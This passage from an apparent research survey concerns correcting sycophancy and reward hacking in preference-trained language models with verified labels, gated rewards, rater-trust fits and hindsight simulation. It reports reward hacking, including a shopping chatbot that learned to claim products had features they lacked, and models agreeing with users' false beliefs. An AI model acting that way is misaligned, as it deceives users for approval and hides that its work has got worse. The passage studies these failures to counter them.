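In the planet example, when three in four raters prefer "Mercury", λ is log 3, or about 1.1, at every β. At β = 1, this correction lowers the share of "Mercury" answers from 67% to the base model's 40%. It doesn't lower the share below that, so if the base model is already sycophantic, the corrected model will be too.

The penalty also leaves the weight on approval unchanged. It lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, which corresponds to changing b₂ but not b₃ in the regression above. In the earlier example, 1% of the base model's agreeing answers are very persuasive and earn far more reward than corrections do. At β = 3, a penalty of 0.47 reduces agreement from 73% to 40%, which is the base model's rate. But 99% of the remaining agreeing answers are very persuasive, so a developer who counted only how often the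 model agreed would miss the difference from the base model.

Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. They didn't train a model with either version. As evidence, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to look for markers of sycophancy inside the reward model. Penalising those markers reduced sycophancy in several open models. This supports the general approach, but not the claim that Shapira and colleagues' λ is the least disruptive choice in practice.

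The method needs a detector of agreement with the user and a way to tell whether the user's belief is false. One check of the belief covers every answer to that prompt, so it takes less work than checking each answer. If nobody has checked the belief, the developer has to guess. Suppose a user correctly says that Venus is the hottest planet, and three in four raters prefer the answer that agrees. If the developer wrongly guesses that the belief is false, a penalty of log 3 would cancel the correct answer's whole advantage. Skipping the penalty on unchecked prompts avoids this mistake but still rewards sycophancy on those prompts. The detector can also miss endorsements, since an answer may endorse a belief through tone or selective framing, and training would favour whatever endorsements it misses.

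### Learning how much to trust each rater

Another approach assigns the error to people instead of situations. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, each rater k has a trust weight α_k, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(rater k prefers z₁ to z₂) = σ(α_k × (r(z₁) − r(z₂)))

A positive weight means the rater tends to agree with the shared reward, and a weight near zero means the rater's choices look random. A negative weight means the rater tends to choose the worse option, so the fit reverses those choices and learns from them. The method estimates all the weights and the reward together, without verified labels.

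Without verified labels, the data can't determine the sign of the reward, because reversing it along with the sign of every trust weight leaves all the predicted choices the same. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so that the majority determines the initial sign. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who systematically preferred the worse option, this method recovered the correct sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who preferred the worse option, it failed in every run.

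When most raters are reliable, the gains can be large. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, with one of four raters reversed, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. Standard training, which trusts all raters equally, stayed near zero. Raters who were consistently wrong were also more useful than raters who guessed. In a simulated walking task with two reliable raters and three who guessed, replacing one guesser with a reversed rater raised the final score from 263 to 533 after 500 comparisons.

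The assumption behind these results fails when raters share misconceptions. If three of four raters hold the same false beliefs, the method will treat those beliefs as the truth and give a negative weight to the fourth rater, who knows better. Hosseini and colleagues warn of a related danger on questions of value, where reversing a minority's choices would override legitimate preferences.

A single weight per rater also can't capture the pattern in the regression example, where the same people judge well until the user states a belief. Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work to vary trust by situation and to use outside evidence to fix the direction. Verified labels could make both possible. A developer could add the rater's identity to the regression as a feature, then use the checks to learn whose approval deserves weight, and when.

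### Why adding correctness to approval isn't enough

A developer who can check every training answer might simply add the two signals together:

reward = w × y + (1 − w) × s

Here s is an approval score between 0 and 1, and w is the weight on correctness. As with the combined reward signals in the GPT-4o update, too much weight on approval lets a well-liked wrong answer score higher than a correct one. If w is above 0.5, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

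Even then, the model can gain reward by becoming less accurate, because training raises the average reward over many answers. Suppose w = 0.8, and a more polished style raises the average approval score from 0.3 to 0.8 but reduces the share of correct answers from 70% to 60%. The average reward then rises from 0.62 to 0.64. On questions that the model can't yet answer, approval is the only part of the reward that it can improve.

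Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a training run that went wrong in this way. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward combined an F1 score for overlap with the known answer, a bonus for using words found in the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on questions held back from training had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

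Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and so doubled it, but the run collapsed again. The extra rewards came from automatic measures of the model's behavior, not from human approval, but they were added to the total in the same way, and the model could earn them without answering correctly.

### Paying other rewards only for correct answers

Verma's remedy was to multiply the extra rewards by a gate that depends on correctness:

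reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (extra rewards − penalties)

The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer gets no reward for looking well researched. It also incurs no penalties, so the reward doesn't push a model to search less when its answer will be wrong anyway. Verma chose a smooth gate because an all-or-nothing one would give no credit to a nearly right answer.

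Verma reports that this stopped the reward from rising while accuracy fell, and that a comparison run without the gate did worse. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two evaluations of the best resulting agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

With a gate, the model can still gain by trading correctness for extra rewards, though Verma also argues that it can't. In the polished-style example, if correctness is all or nothing and the approval score stands in for the extra rewards, the average gated reward rises from 0.85 to 0.95 as accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, because the remaining correct answers each earn more. A gate therefore still needs sensible reward weights. Halving the extra rewards would be just enough to remove the incentive in this example.

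The gate can't score an unchecked answer, since F1 requires a known answer. Treating unchecked answers as wrong would withhold the extra rewards from good and bad ones alike. If a task is so hard that nearly every answer fails, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the extra rewards, so Verma recommends first training it on worked examples or easier questions.

### Ranking correctness first

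Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, avoid choosing a weight. For each question the model writes a group of answers, eight in the main experiments. An automatic check marks each one right or wrong, and a second model scores the quality of its reasoning, which the researchers treat as a preference signal. They sort the answers by correctness first and use the preference score only to order answers with the same mark. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

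advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

where G is the number of answers in the group. The top answer gets +2, the bottom one −2, and the rest fall at equal intervals between them.

The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters against real answer keys in mathematics and medicine, and against experts' published assessments of bias in clinical trials. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy was:

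| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Sum, equal weights | 37.5% |
| Sum, 80% correctness | 39.5% |
| Sum, 20% correctness | 36.0% |
| Correctness first, then preference (G3PO) | 42.1% |

Combining the two signals added almost nothing to the score when they were summed with equal weights, but 4.7 points when they were ranked. Each method was trained only once for the mathematics results, so the smaller differences may be noise, but G3PO beat every weighted sum on all seven benchmarks. It also beat training on correctness alone in medical reasoning (65.2% to 62.7%) and bias assessment (59.5% to 57.7%), where the researchers did not test weighted sums.

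When training on mathematics ran three times as long, the preference score with the sum rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With G3PO, the preference score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. The answers also became nearly twice as long. Ranking reduced the damage from optimizing the preference score but didn't prevent it.

Part of the reason may be the ranking itself, which puts correctness first and uses the preference score to break ties. Suppose a group mixes plain answers, 70% of them correct, with polished answers, 60% of them correct, and the polished ones always have the higher preference score. A polished answer beats a plain one when both are right, when both are wrong, and when only the polished one is right. This happens in 72% of comparisons between the two styles, so training favours the less accurate style even though the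 ranking puts correctness first.

Wrong answers can also receive a positive advantage. If only one answer in eight is correct, that answer gets +2, but the best-liked wrong answer gets +1.43, and training makes both more likely. If all eight are wrong, the best-liked one gets the full +2. The same happens when there are no verified labels, because every answer ties on correctness and the method ranks them by preference alone.

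G3PO and the gate therefore suit tasks where a program can check every answer as the model trains. An expert who needs an hour or more per review could not keep up with eight answers to each of thousands of questions. One could instead fit the regression to a smaller set of expert labels and use its estimated probability of correctness in place of y, in either the gate or the ranking. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

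## How many verified labels are needed, and what is approval data still good for?

The regression weights in the previous section came from four known percentages. In practice, a developer has to estimate those percentages from checked answers, and the number of checks needed depends mostly on how common the troublesome kind of answer is.

### Counting labels for a rare fault

Suppose approval misleads on one kind of answer, which makes up 1% of what an assistant writes, and the developer verifies answers chosen at random. The chance that n verified answers include none of that kind is 0.99ⁿ. Verifying 100 answers gives a 63% chance of including at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 300.

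One case proves little. In the earlier example, one approved answer in ten is wrong even where approval works well, so a single approved mistake could come from either group. To estimate the weight on approval for the rare kind, the developer needs both approved and disapproved answers of that kind. With m of each, the standard error of the weight is

√( 1/(m p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(m p₀(1 − p₀)) )

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of approved and disapproved answers that are correct. For answers that echo the user, the example put these at 45% and 40%, which gives about 2.9/√m. If raters approve half of such answers, the developer needs roughly this many random labels:

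| Share of all answers | 95% chance of seeing one | Weight to within ±1 | Weight to within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 630 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63,000 | 250,000 |

An expert review cost $86 in *GDPval*. At that price, 25,000 labels would cost more than $2 million, and 99% of them would go to answers where approval already works.

The stronger the optimisation pressure β, the more precisely a developer needs to estimate the weight. If the fitted log-odds serve as the reward, an error of 0.5 in the weight changes the odds between an approved and a disapproved answer by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 12 at β = 5. If β doubles, the developer has to halve the error to keep that factor fixed, which takes four times as many labels.

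A rough estimate needs far fewer labels. About 2,000 random labels would include 20 answers of the rare kind, giving a 95% interval for their weight of about −1.6 to 2.0. That is enough to reject the weight of 3.0 that holds elsewhere, but not to tell whether approval counts slightly for or against an answer.

### Splitting a budget between cheap and good labels

These counts treat the verified labels as the developer's only information, but approval is also information, and it may be worth buying more of it instead of more checks. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of this trade-off. They took multiple-choice and yes/no tasks and recast them as true-or-false judgements. A small model supplied the weak labels, and the known answers served as the good labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak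 labels and then on the good ones.

They set the price of a good label at $1 and of a weak one at $0.10. The dollar is fictitious, so a budget of $64 simply means the price of 64 good labels. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money fell into three regimes:

- Up to $64, the whole budget should go on weak labels. The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, and ten rough labels teach the model more than one good one.
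- From $256 to $512, a mixture works best. Weak labels bring the model close to the best they can achieve, after which good labels add more per dollar.
- From about $1,024, the developer can afford enough good labels to train on them alone.

A breakdown for three of the tasks shows the accuracy of the best split at each budget, where guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
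|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels are cheap, so when they made up 90% of the labels at the $257 budget, they took about half of the money, and when they made up 30% at the $1,025 budget, they took about 4%. When Mallen and Belrose used a stronger model to produce the weak labels, mixing had less of an advantage because weak labels alone did better. Using the trained model's uncertainty to choose which examples got good labels helped a little at $257.

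Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on 256 or 1,024 good examples did not reliably draw out what Llama-3 8B knew, but it drew out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so weak labels did not help at any budget. GPT-4o mini had already received extensive further training, which may explain part of the difference.

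This is probably because the models had already learned most of the answers in their original training, and a few examples were enough to specify the task. A larger model may have learned that Venus is the hottest planet, but estimating where raters go wrong still requires evidence about how often people approve of the answer "Mercury".

The weak labels in this experiment also differ from approval. They came from a small model that had first learned each task from 8,000 true labels, which the budgets don't include. Its errors came from limited ability, not from a shared bias such as favouring agreement, which a model can learn as if it were part of the task. The dollar thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how many verified labels an approval reward needs, though the three regimes may well occur in the same order.

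A later study, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), divided a budget between worked examples for the model to imitate and comparisons between answers. Below 1,000 annotated examples, imitation alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture worked best, often with the share of comparisons growing as the budget grew. Both kinds of data cost money in this study, so it shows when preferences are worth collecting, but not how to correct them.

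A classifier trained on a few labels can also produce many more. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted a simple classifier to a language model's internal activations using 500 labelled pairs of answers, then used it to label 50,000 other pairs. Training on these new labels consistently beat training on the 500 pairs directly. For their smallest model, the classifier agreed with the original labels on only 58% to 75% of pairs, depending on the dataset. These were preference labels, so the method would copy raters' misconceptions too. With 500 verified labels, the classifier might instead learn to label which answers are correct, but the experiments didn't test that.

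### How far to lean on the cheap labels

A developer can use verified labels to measure the error in approval labels. Suppose an AI judge marks 80% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check another 100 answers and find 70% correct, while the judge marks 82% of the same 100 as correct. The judge overestimated the share of correct answers by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 68%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. On average, its estimate is right however biased the judge is.

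The experts' 100 checks limit the estimate's precision. Judging ten million answers instead of 10,000 would make the 80% more precise, but not the 12 points. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for training. If the cheap labels must not bias the training signal at all, then however many of them there are, the signal's variance can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of good labels and S is the variation in them that the cheap labels can't predict.

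Their method accepts some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight to put on correcting their bias is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B measures how far the cheap labels pull training off course on average. For B = 0.1 and S = 1, the weight is 0.2 with 25 good labels, 0.5 with 100, and 0.9 with 900. A developer with very few good labels should thus rely mainly on the cheap ones and shift towards the correction as checks accumulate. In practice B is unknown, so the method estimates it during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that allow no bias, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

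Defining B as an average over all answers causes a problem for an approval reward. Suppose the cheap labels have a bias of 1 on 1% of answers and none elsewhere. Then B is only 0.01, and with 300 good labels the formula gives the correction a weight of 3%. That weight is right for the average answer, but strong optimisation could push the model towards the biased 1%, where the correction barely changes the reward. The regression avoids this by giving each situation its own weight, but it needs the label counts above.

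Adding a small number of good labels can make results worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) combined repeated verdicts from AI judges with human labels and measured how well the result ranked unlabelled items. It used AUC, the chance that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random ranking. When the judges could barely distinguish the two classes, AUC was 0.650 with no human labels, 0.517 with 5% of items labelled, and 0.648 with half labelled.

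The fall came from fits that treated a judge's "yes" as evidence for "no". Assuming in advance that judges do better than chance would prevent this, but that isn't safe when correcting approval, because raters may really prefer the wrong answer in some kinds of cases. A more cautious approach is to start from the weight that holds for answers in general and move away from it only as far as the labels for a particular kind of answer justify.

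### When approval data reduces the number of true labels

Approval can fill in for missing checks, but a model may also learn most of what an expert knows from it and need the expert's labels only for the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove this is possible under four conditions, which they explain using the example of the student and the experienced doctor from the first section. A doctor's policy here is the range of advice the doctor might give a patient, with the probability of each piece of advice.

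1. The two doctors group patients in the same way. The student has the same policy for two patients exactly when the experienced doctor does.
2. Every policy that the experienced doctor uses for some patient is one that the student uses for some patient, though perhaps the wrong one.
3. The student's policies vary in only a limited number of ways, so that D numbers are enough to identify any of them. Sensible medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text, which makes this plausible.
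4. If the student treats two patients similarly, the experienced doctor doesn't treat them very differently. A student who prescribes doses close to the right ones would satisfy this.

When all four hold, the experienced doctor's policy is the student's with one extra step. One part of the model turns the patient's description into a point in a small space, and another turns that point into advice. We can train both parts on the student's plentiful data and use the experienced doctor's data only to train an adapter between them, which moves each point to where the experienced doctor would put it. For morning headaches, the adapter would move the point from "painkillers" to "blood test".

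The gain comes from the low dimension, D, of that space. In the theorem, the number of expert labels that guarantees an error below ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(D+2). Without the student's data, D is replaced by D′, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompt, which is usually much larger. Halving ε multiplies that number of labels by 16 with the student's data if D = 2, and by about 4 million without it if D′ = 20.

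These numbers are upper limits on how many labels are needed, so they do not prove that learning from the expert alone would take millions of times more. The theorem also assumes that the shared parts have already been learned perfectly from the student's data. A poster for the 2025 conference version gives an example that meets the conditions, where the student's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by five. This student spreads probability more evenly across the answers but always ranks them in the right order, so correcting it is much easier than correcting raters who prefer a wrong answer.

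Now suppose the doctors group patients differently. The student recommends painkillers for every headache, but the experienced doctor orders a blood test for headaches that start after lying down. The adapter receives the same input for all these patients, so it can't separate the two kinds of headache. If the two kinds are equally common, the best it can learn is to recommend each option half the time for everyone. More expert labels would make the estimate of that split more precise, but they wouldn't help any patient.

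Sycophancy can cause the same problem. Suppose one user says that Venus is the hottest planet, another says that it is Mercury, and a model trained on approval replies "Yes, that's right" to both. An adapter that receives only the model's intended reply gets the same input in both cases, so it can't correct only the user who is wrong. The prompts still differ, so a correction that uses them directly could distinguish the two cases, but it would lose the theorem's saving in labels.

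Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary raters may not meet the conditions. They wouldn't expect the first condition to hold for crowd workers with no medical background, and they find the second less plausible for raters who lack the basic concepts of the field. They rule out the fourth for preferences from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and for raters who may be adversarial. Thumbs-up ratings from an assistant's users seem closer to these cases than to a student doctor's judgements. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, such ratings may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

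### A verified core for millions of comparisons

The largest practical example of combining the two kinds of data is a family of open reward models from Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million pairs of answers whose existing preference labels varied in quality, and ended up with 26 million they trusted enough to train on.

People verified a small "gold" set of pairs, following written rules that required them to search the web for factual claims and run the code for programming questions. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, guided by similar gold examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, found the gold pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like those for the next round. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team switched to automatic filters. They used a second reward model,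 trained only on the human-verified pairs, to help choose which of the remaining labels to keep.

The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The gain was larger on a benchmark that tests for objectively correct answers (from 64.4% to 83.4%) than on a related one that tests for human preferences (from 64.2% to 77.3%). Quantity alone had little effect. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained with 12 million additional unfiltered pairs did no better than the one trained on the small starting set.

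To find out which part of the process mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of curation. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. A separate comparison varied what the people had to work with:

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
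| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first of these gains is within the 0.6 points by which the three sets of pairs differed anyway. Most approval data comes from people reading two answers and picking one, and labels made this way added almost nothing to a reward model that had already learned from good data. The same people's labels helped much more when they had the means to check the answers. Most gold labels are still preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the value of knowing whether an answer is correct, but it suggests that checking matters more than having a human do the labelling.

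Even bad labels had some use once the team knew which ones were bad. The team reversed the labels on the 14 million pairs that the filters had rejected and added those pairs to the training data. The average rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

### Reducing sycophancy without correctness labels

The results so far suggest that a developer needs at least some verified labels, but Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reduced sycophancy without any. They adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys whose answers nobody can check. It rewards a respondent whose answer is more common than respondents predicted.

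In their version, 64 answers from one model take the place of the respondents. The model gives all 64 to the same true-or-false question after a user has stated an opinion, and with each answer it guesses what percentage of people would say "true". If 60% of the answers are "true" but the typical guess was 50%, each "true" answer scores log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and each "false" answer scores log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A second term in the score rewards accurate guesses.

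The guesses should allow for answers that merely copy the user, so answers that reflect the model's own belief should be more common than predicted and earn more. Given some strong assumptions about how the model forms its beliefs, the researchers prove that honest answers have the higher expected reward in large groups, but not that training will make the model honest.

Their main test used SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1,000 synthetic questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths. They trained on 800 and tested on 100, asking each test question with and without the user's opinion. Two of the methods they compared learned from the correct answers. One rewarded correctness directly, and the other trained the model to imitate correct answers to questions with made-up user opinions attached.

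| Training | Correct answers used | Answers that changed with the user's opinion | Accuracy when the user gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | No | 23% → 4% | +13 points |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 23% → 5% | +17 points |
| Imitating correct answers | Yes | 24% → 1% | +22 points |

The four-point gap between the first two rows is only four of the 100 test questions, and each method had just one training run. Imitation did best and used about one-eightieth as much computing power as the truth serum.

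The result held up poorly on other models. With the ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points on Phi-3-mini, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to pick a version of the model from midway through training. But in conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

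This weakens the case for verified labels where a model knows the right answer and gives a different one to please the user. SmolLM3 seems to have been in that position. Neither the truth serum nor the correctness reward made it more accurate with the ordinary prompt when the user gave no opinion, so it had little to learn from correct answers beyond ignoring the user's opinion. The case for verified labels is unaffected where the model is mistaken. If most of its 64 answers were "Mercury" because it believed that, the reward would not favour "Venus". Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's false beliefs.

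One of their failed runs also shows why a developer who trains without correct answers should still check some of the model's answers against them. When they left out the reward for accurate guesses, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. With the prompt used in training, the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion fell by 24 points, but accuracy fell by 25. The selection rule used only the first measure, so it treated the run as a success and kept the model. Verified labels for a few dozen randomly chosen questions would usually reveal a drop in accuracy that large, while fitting a weight for a rare kind of answer takes thousands.

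## What if the outcome comes late, is seen only for some answers, or is itself wrong?

The label counts in the previous section assume that a developer can check any answer promptly and that the check is right. Many of the outcomes that matter most to users can't be checked this way. Someone who asks an assistant which television to buy finds out whether the advice was good only after buying one, and may never tell the developer.

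### What an immediate rating measures

If users rate the conversation as soon as it ends, the rating reflects how they expect the purchase to turn out. The assistant's answer shapes that expectation, so training can raise the rating by making users more hopeful. Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the user, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and the television on offer has a 30% chance of being suitable. A user who is told this buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant instead says the television is ideal and the user is 95% convinced, the user expects 0.9 and rates the conversation highly, even though the purchase is worth −0.4 on average.

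Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. A model simulates what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback. In the main task, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of prices and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer needed one particular feature, and some also wanted the lowest price.

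True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions had the required 8K resolution and were priced at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons per task, 10,000 of them for training. The table shows results for a chatbot based on the smaller Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

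| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction at the end of the chat (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained with immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. By the end, customers would have been better off buying nothing, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained with simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together.

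Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to make imaginary purchases with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, whose replies were written in advance. Average satisfaction straight after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the version trained with hindsight. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, satisfaction averaged 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.71 for the hindsight version. True utility was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback version and +0.43 for the hindsight version, and buyers regretted 64% and 23% of their purchases, respectively.

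### Can an inaccurate simulator help?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be wrong and still help, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people. The last row of the table supports this. The 7B model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but using it preserved most of the improvement.

The argument holds when errors are equally likely whatever the customer buys. If the simulator reports the wrong result 20% of the time, and outcomes are worth +1 or −1, the average reported outcome is 0.6 times the true average, so better advice still scores higher. This ranking is preserved at any error rate below 50%.

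However, the chatbot also influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly gives every cheap television 8K resolution, training will favour recommending cheap televisions, and the simulated customers will be pleased with them. A test of one weaker simulator in one shopping task can't show how often such errors occur.

Real outcomes can keep a simulator accurate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a model to propose AI research experiments, using a second model's predictions of the results as the reward. The predictions ranked pairs of proposals correctly 61% to 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and this was enough to guide training. The researchers periodically recalibrated the second model on experiments they had actually run, to keep its predictions reliable as the proposals changed.

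A simulated outcome is not a verified one, because it reflects only the simulator's built-in assumptions and adds no new observation of the world. A simulator, like an AI judge, can reproduce people's misconceptions, so its outcomes are better treated as easily produced labels that a developer can calibrate against a smaller number of real outcomes.

### Labels that describe an older model

Waiting for the real outcome means that labels arrive out of date. If outcomes take eight weeks and the developer retrains every week, the newest labels describe the model of eight versions ago. The delay does no harm as long as approved answers of each kind are correct as often now as they were then, but training can change how often they are correct. In the earlier example, very persuasive answers were rare before training and made up most of the model's output after strong pressure, so labels from before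 training would give almost no information about the answers users now receive.

Late labels can still be much better than none. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) tested this on refund decisions, using an agent that estimated the loss from each kind of mistake. The agent could update its estimates from the outcomes of randomly chosen trial actions, and about half of those outcomes arrived in time. When the initial estimates were so out of date that they ranked the options wrongly, the late outcomes reduced losses by 38.5%, to within 1% of what they would have been with the true values. When the initial estimates were already right, the outcomes added a little noise and losses rose slightly.

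A late outcome may also follow a long series of steps without showing which one was at fault. If an assistant guides someone through a ten-step repair and the machine fails a month later, y = 0 applies to the whole conversation. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) weights the credit for each past action by how much its probability under the model rises when the model is given the final result. Its 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 96% of simulated household tasks, compared with 93% for the best competing method. The weights measure how relevant an action looks in hindsight, but that action may not have caused the result.

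### Training on forecasts that have already resolved

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but that the model doesn't know about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took news articles published up to a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The answers became known days to several weeks later. All the events fell after the model's original training data ended, so the researchers could look up the outcomes immediately while the model still had to forecast them.

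They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 such questions from July 2024 to January 2025. For each question, the model wrote four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability p that the event would happen. No human rated the reasoning. The reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't, which is highest on average when p is the true probability.

The test used 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, all from February 2025 or later. Training reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, barely worse than the original model. The trained model also beat a version seven times its size, which scored 0.211. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 22 to 10 percentage points.

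Other teams have since reported similar gains. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training on about 10,000 resolved questions raised a 120-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always guessing 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, improved calibration by 30% to 40% with just over 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

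These results show that real outcomes can train a model well even though each one depends partly on luck. They apply only partly to advice. An election has the same result whatever the model predicts, so a single outcome can score any number of forecasts. But the outcome of a repair depends on which repair the user tried, so we can't observe what would have happened if the model had given a different answer.

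### Using an early indicator

A developer might record whether a machine started on the day it was repaired instead of waiting a year to see whether it is still running. The developer can then estimate the later outcome from how often machines that started after past repairs were still running a year later.

This is valid if the answer has no connection with the late outcome beyond what the early indicator already shows:

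P(y = 1 | indicator, situation, answer) = P(y = 1 | indicator, situation)

Statisticians call an indicator that meets this condition a surrogate. The indicator must also have the same relation to the outcome for the new answers as for the old ones.

Suppose the assistant can recommend replacing a worn belt or taping it. With a new belt, 80% of machines start, and 90% of those are still running a year later. With tape, 95% start, but only 20% of those last the year. Starting is related to lasting the year, but it fails the condition as an indicator because, among machines that start, the choice of repair still makes a large difference to whether they last.

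| Repair | Starts today | Estimated to run in a year | Actually runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New belt | 80% | 69% | 72% |
| Tape | 95% | 82% | 19% |

The estimates in the third column assume that 95% of past repairs used a new belt, so 86% of the machines that started were still running after a year. The estimate was accurate on average for past repairs, but a model trained on it would switch to recommending tape.

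An immediate rating is also an early indicator, and training a model to maximize it can stop it from predicting the outcome. Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

As late outcomes arrive, a developer can test the condition by predicting y from the indicator, then checking whether adding features of the answer, such as which repair it recommended, improves the prediction. If it does, the indicator doesn't capture everything in the answer that helps predict y. The developer needs to repeat the test during training, because an indicator that worked for the base model's answers may not work for the answers that training favours.

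### Outcomes that nobody sees

The result of a recommended repair is visible only if someone carries it out. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A standard example is bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return for trial.

Missing outcomes bias the correction when the decision to follow advice depends on something the developer doesn't record. Suppose an assistant suggests 1,000 repairs and users approve of half. They carry out 90% of the repairs they approve of, whether or not the advice is correct. They usually ignore the rest, unless a mechanic they know looks at the suggestion and agrees.

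| User's verdict | Correct among all answers | Correct among answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 of 500 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Disapproved | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |

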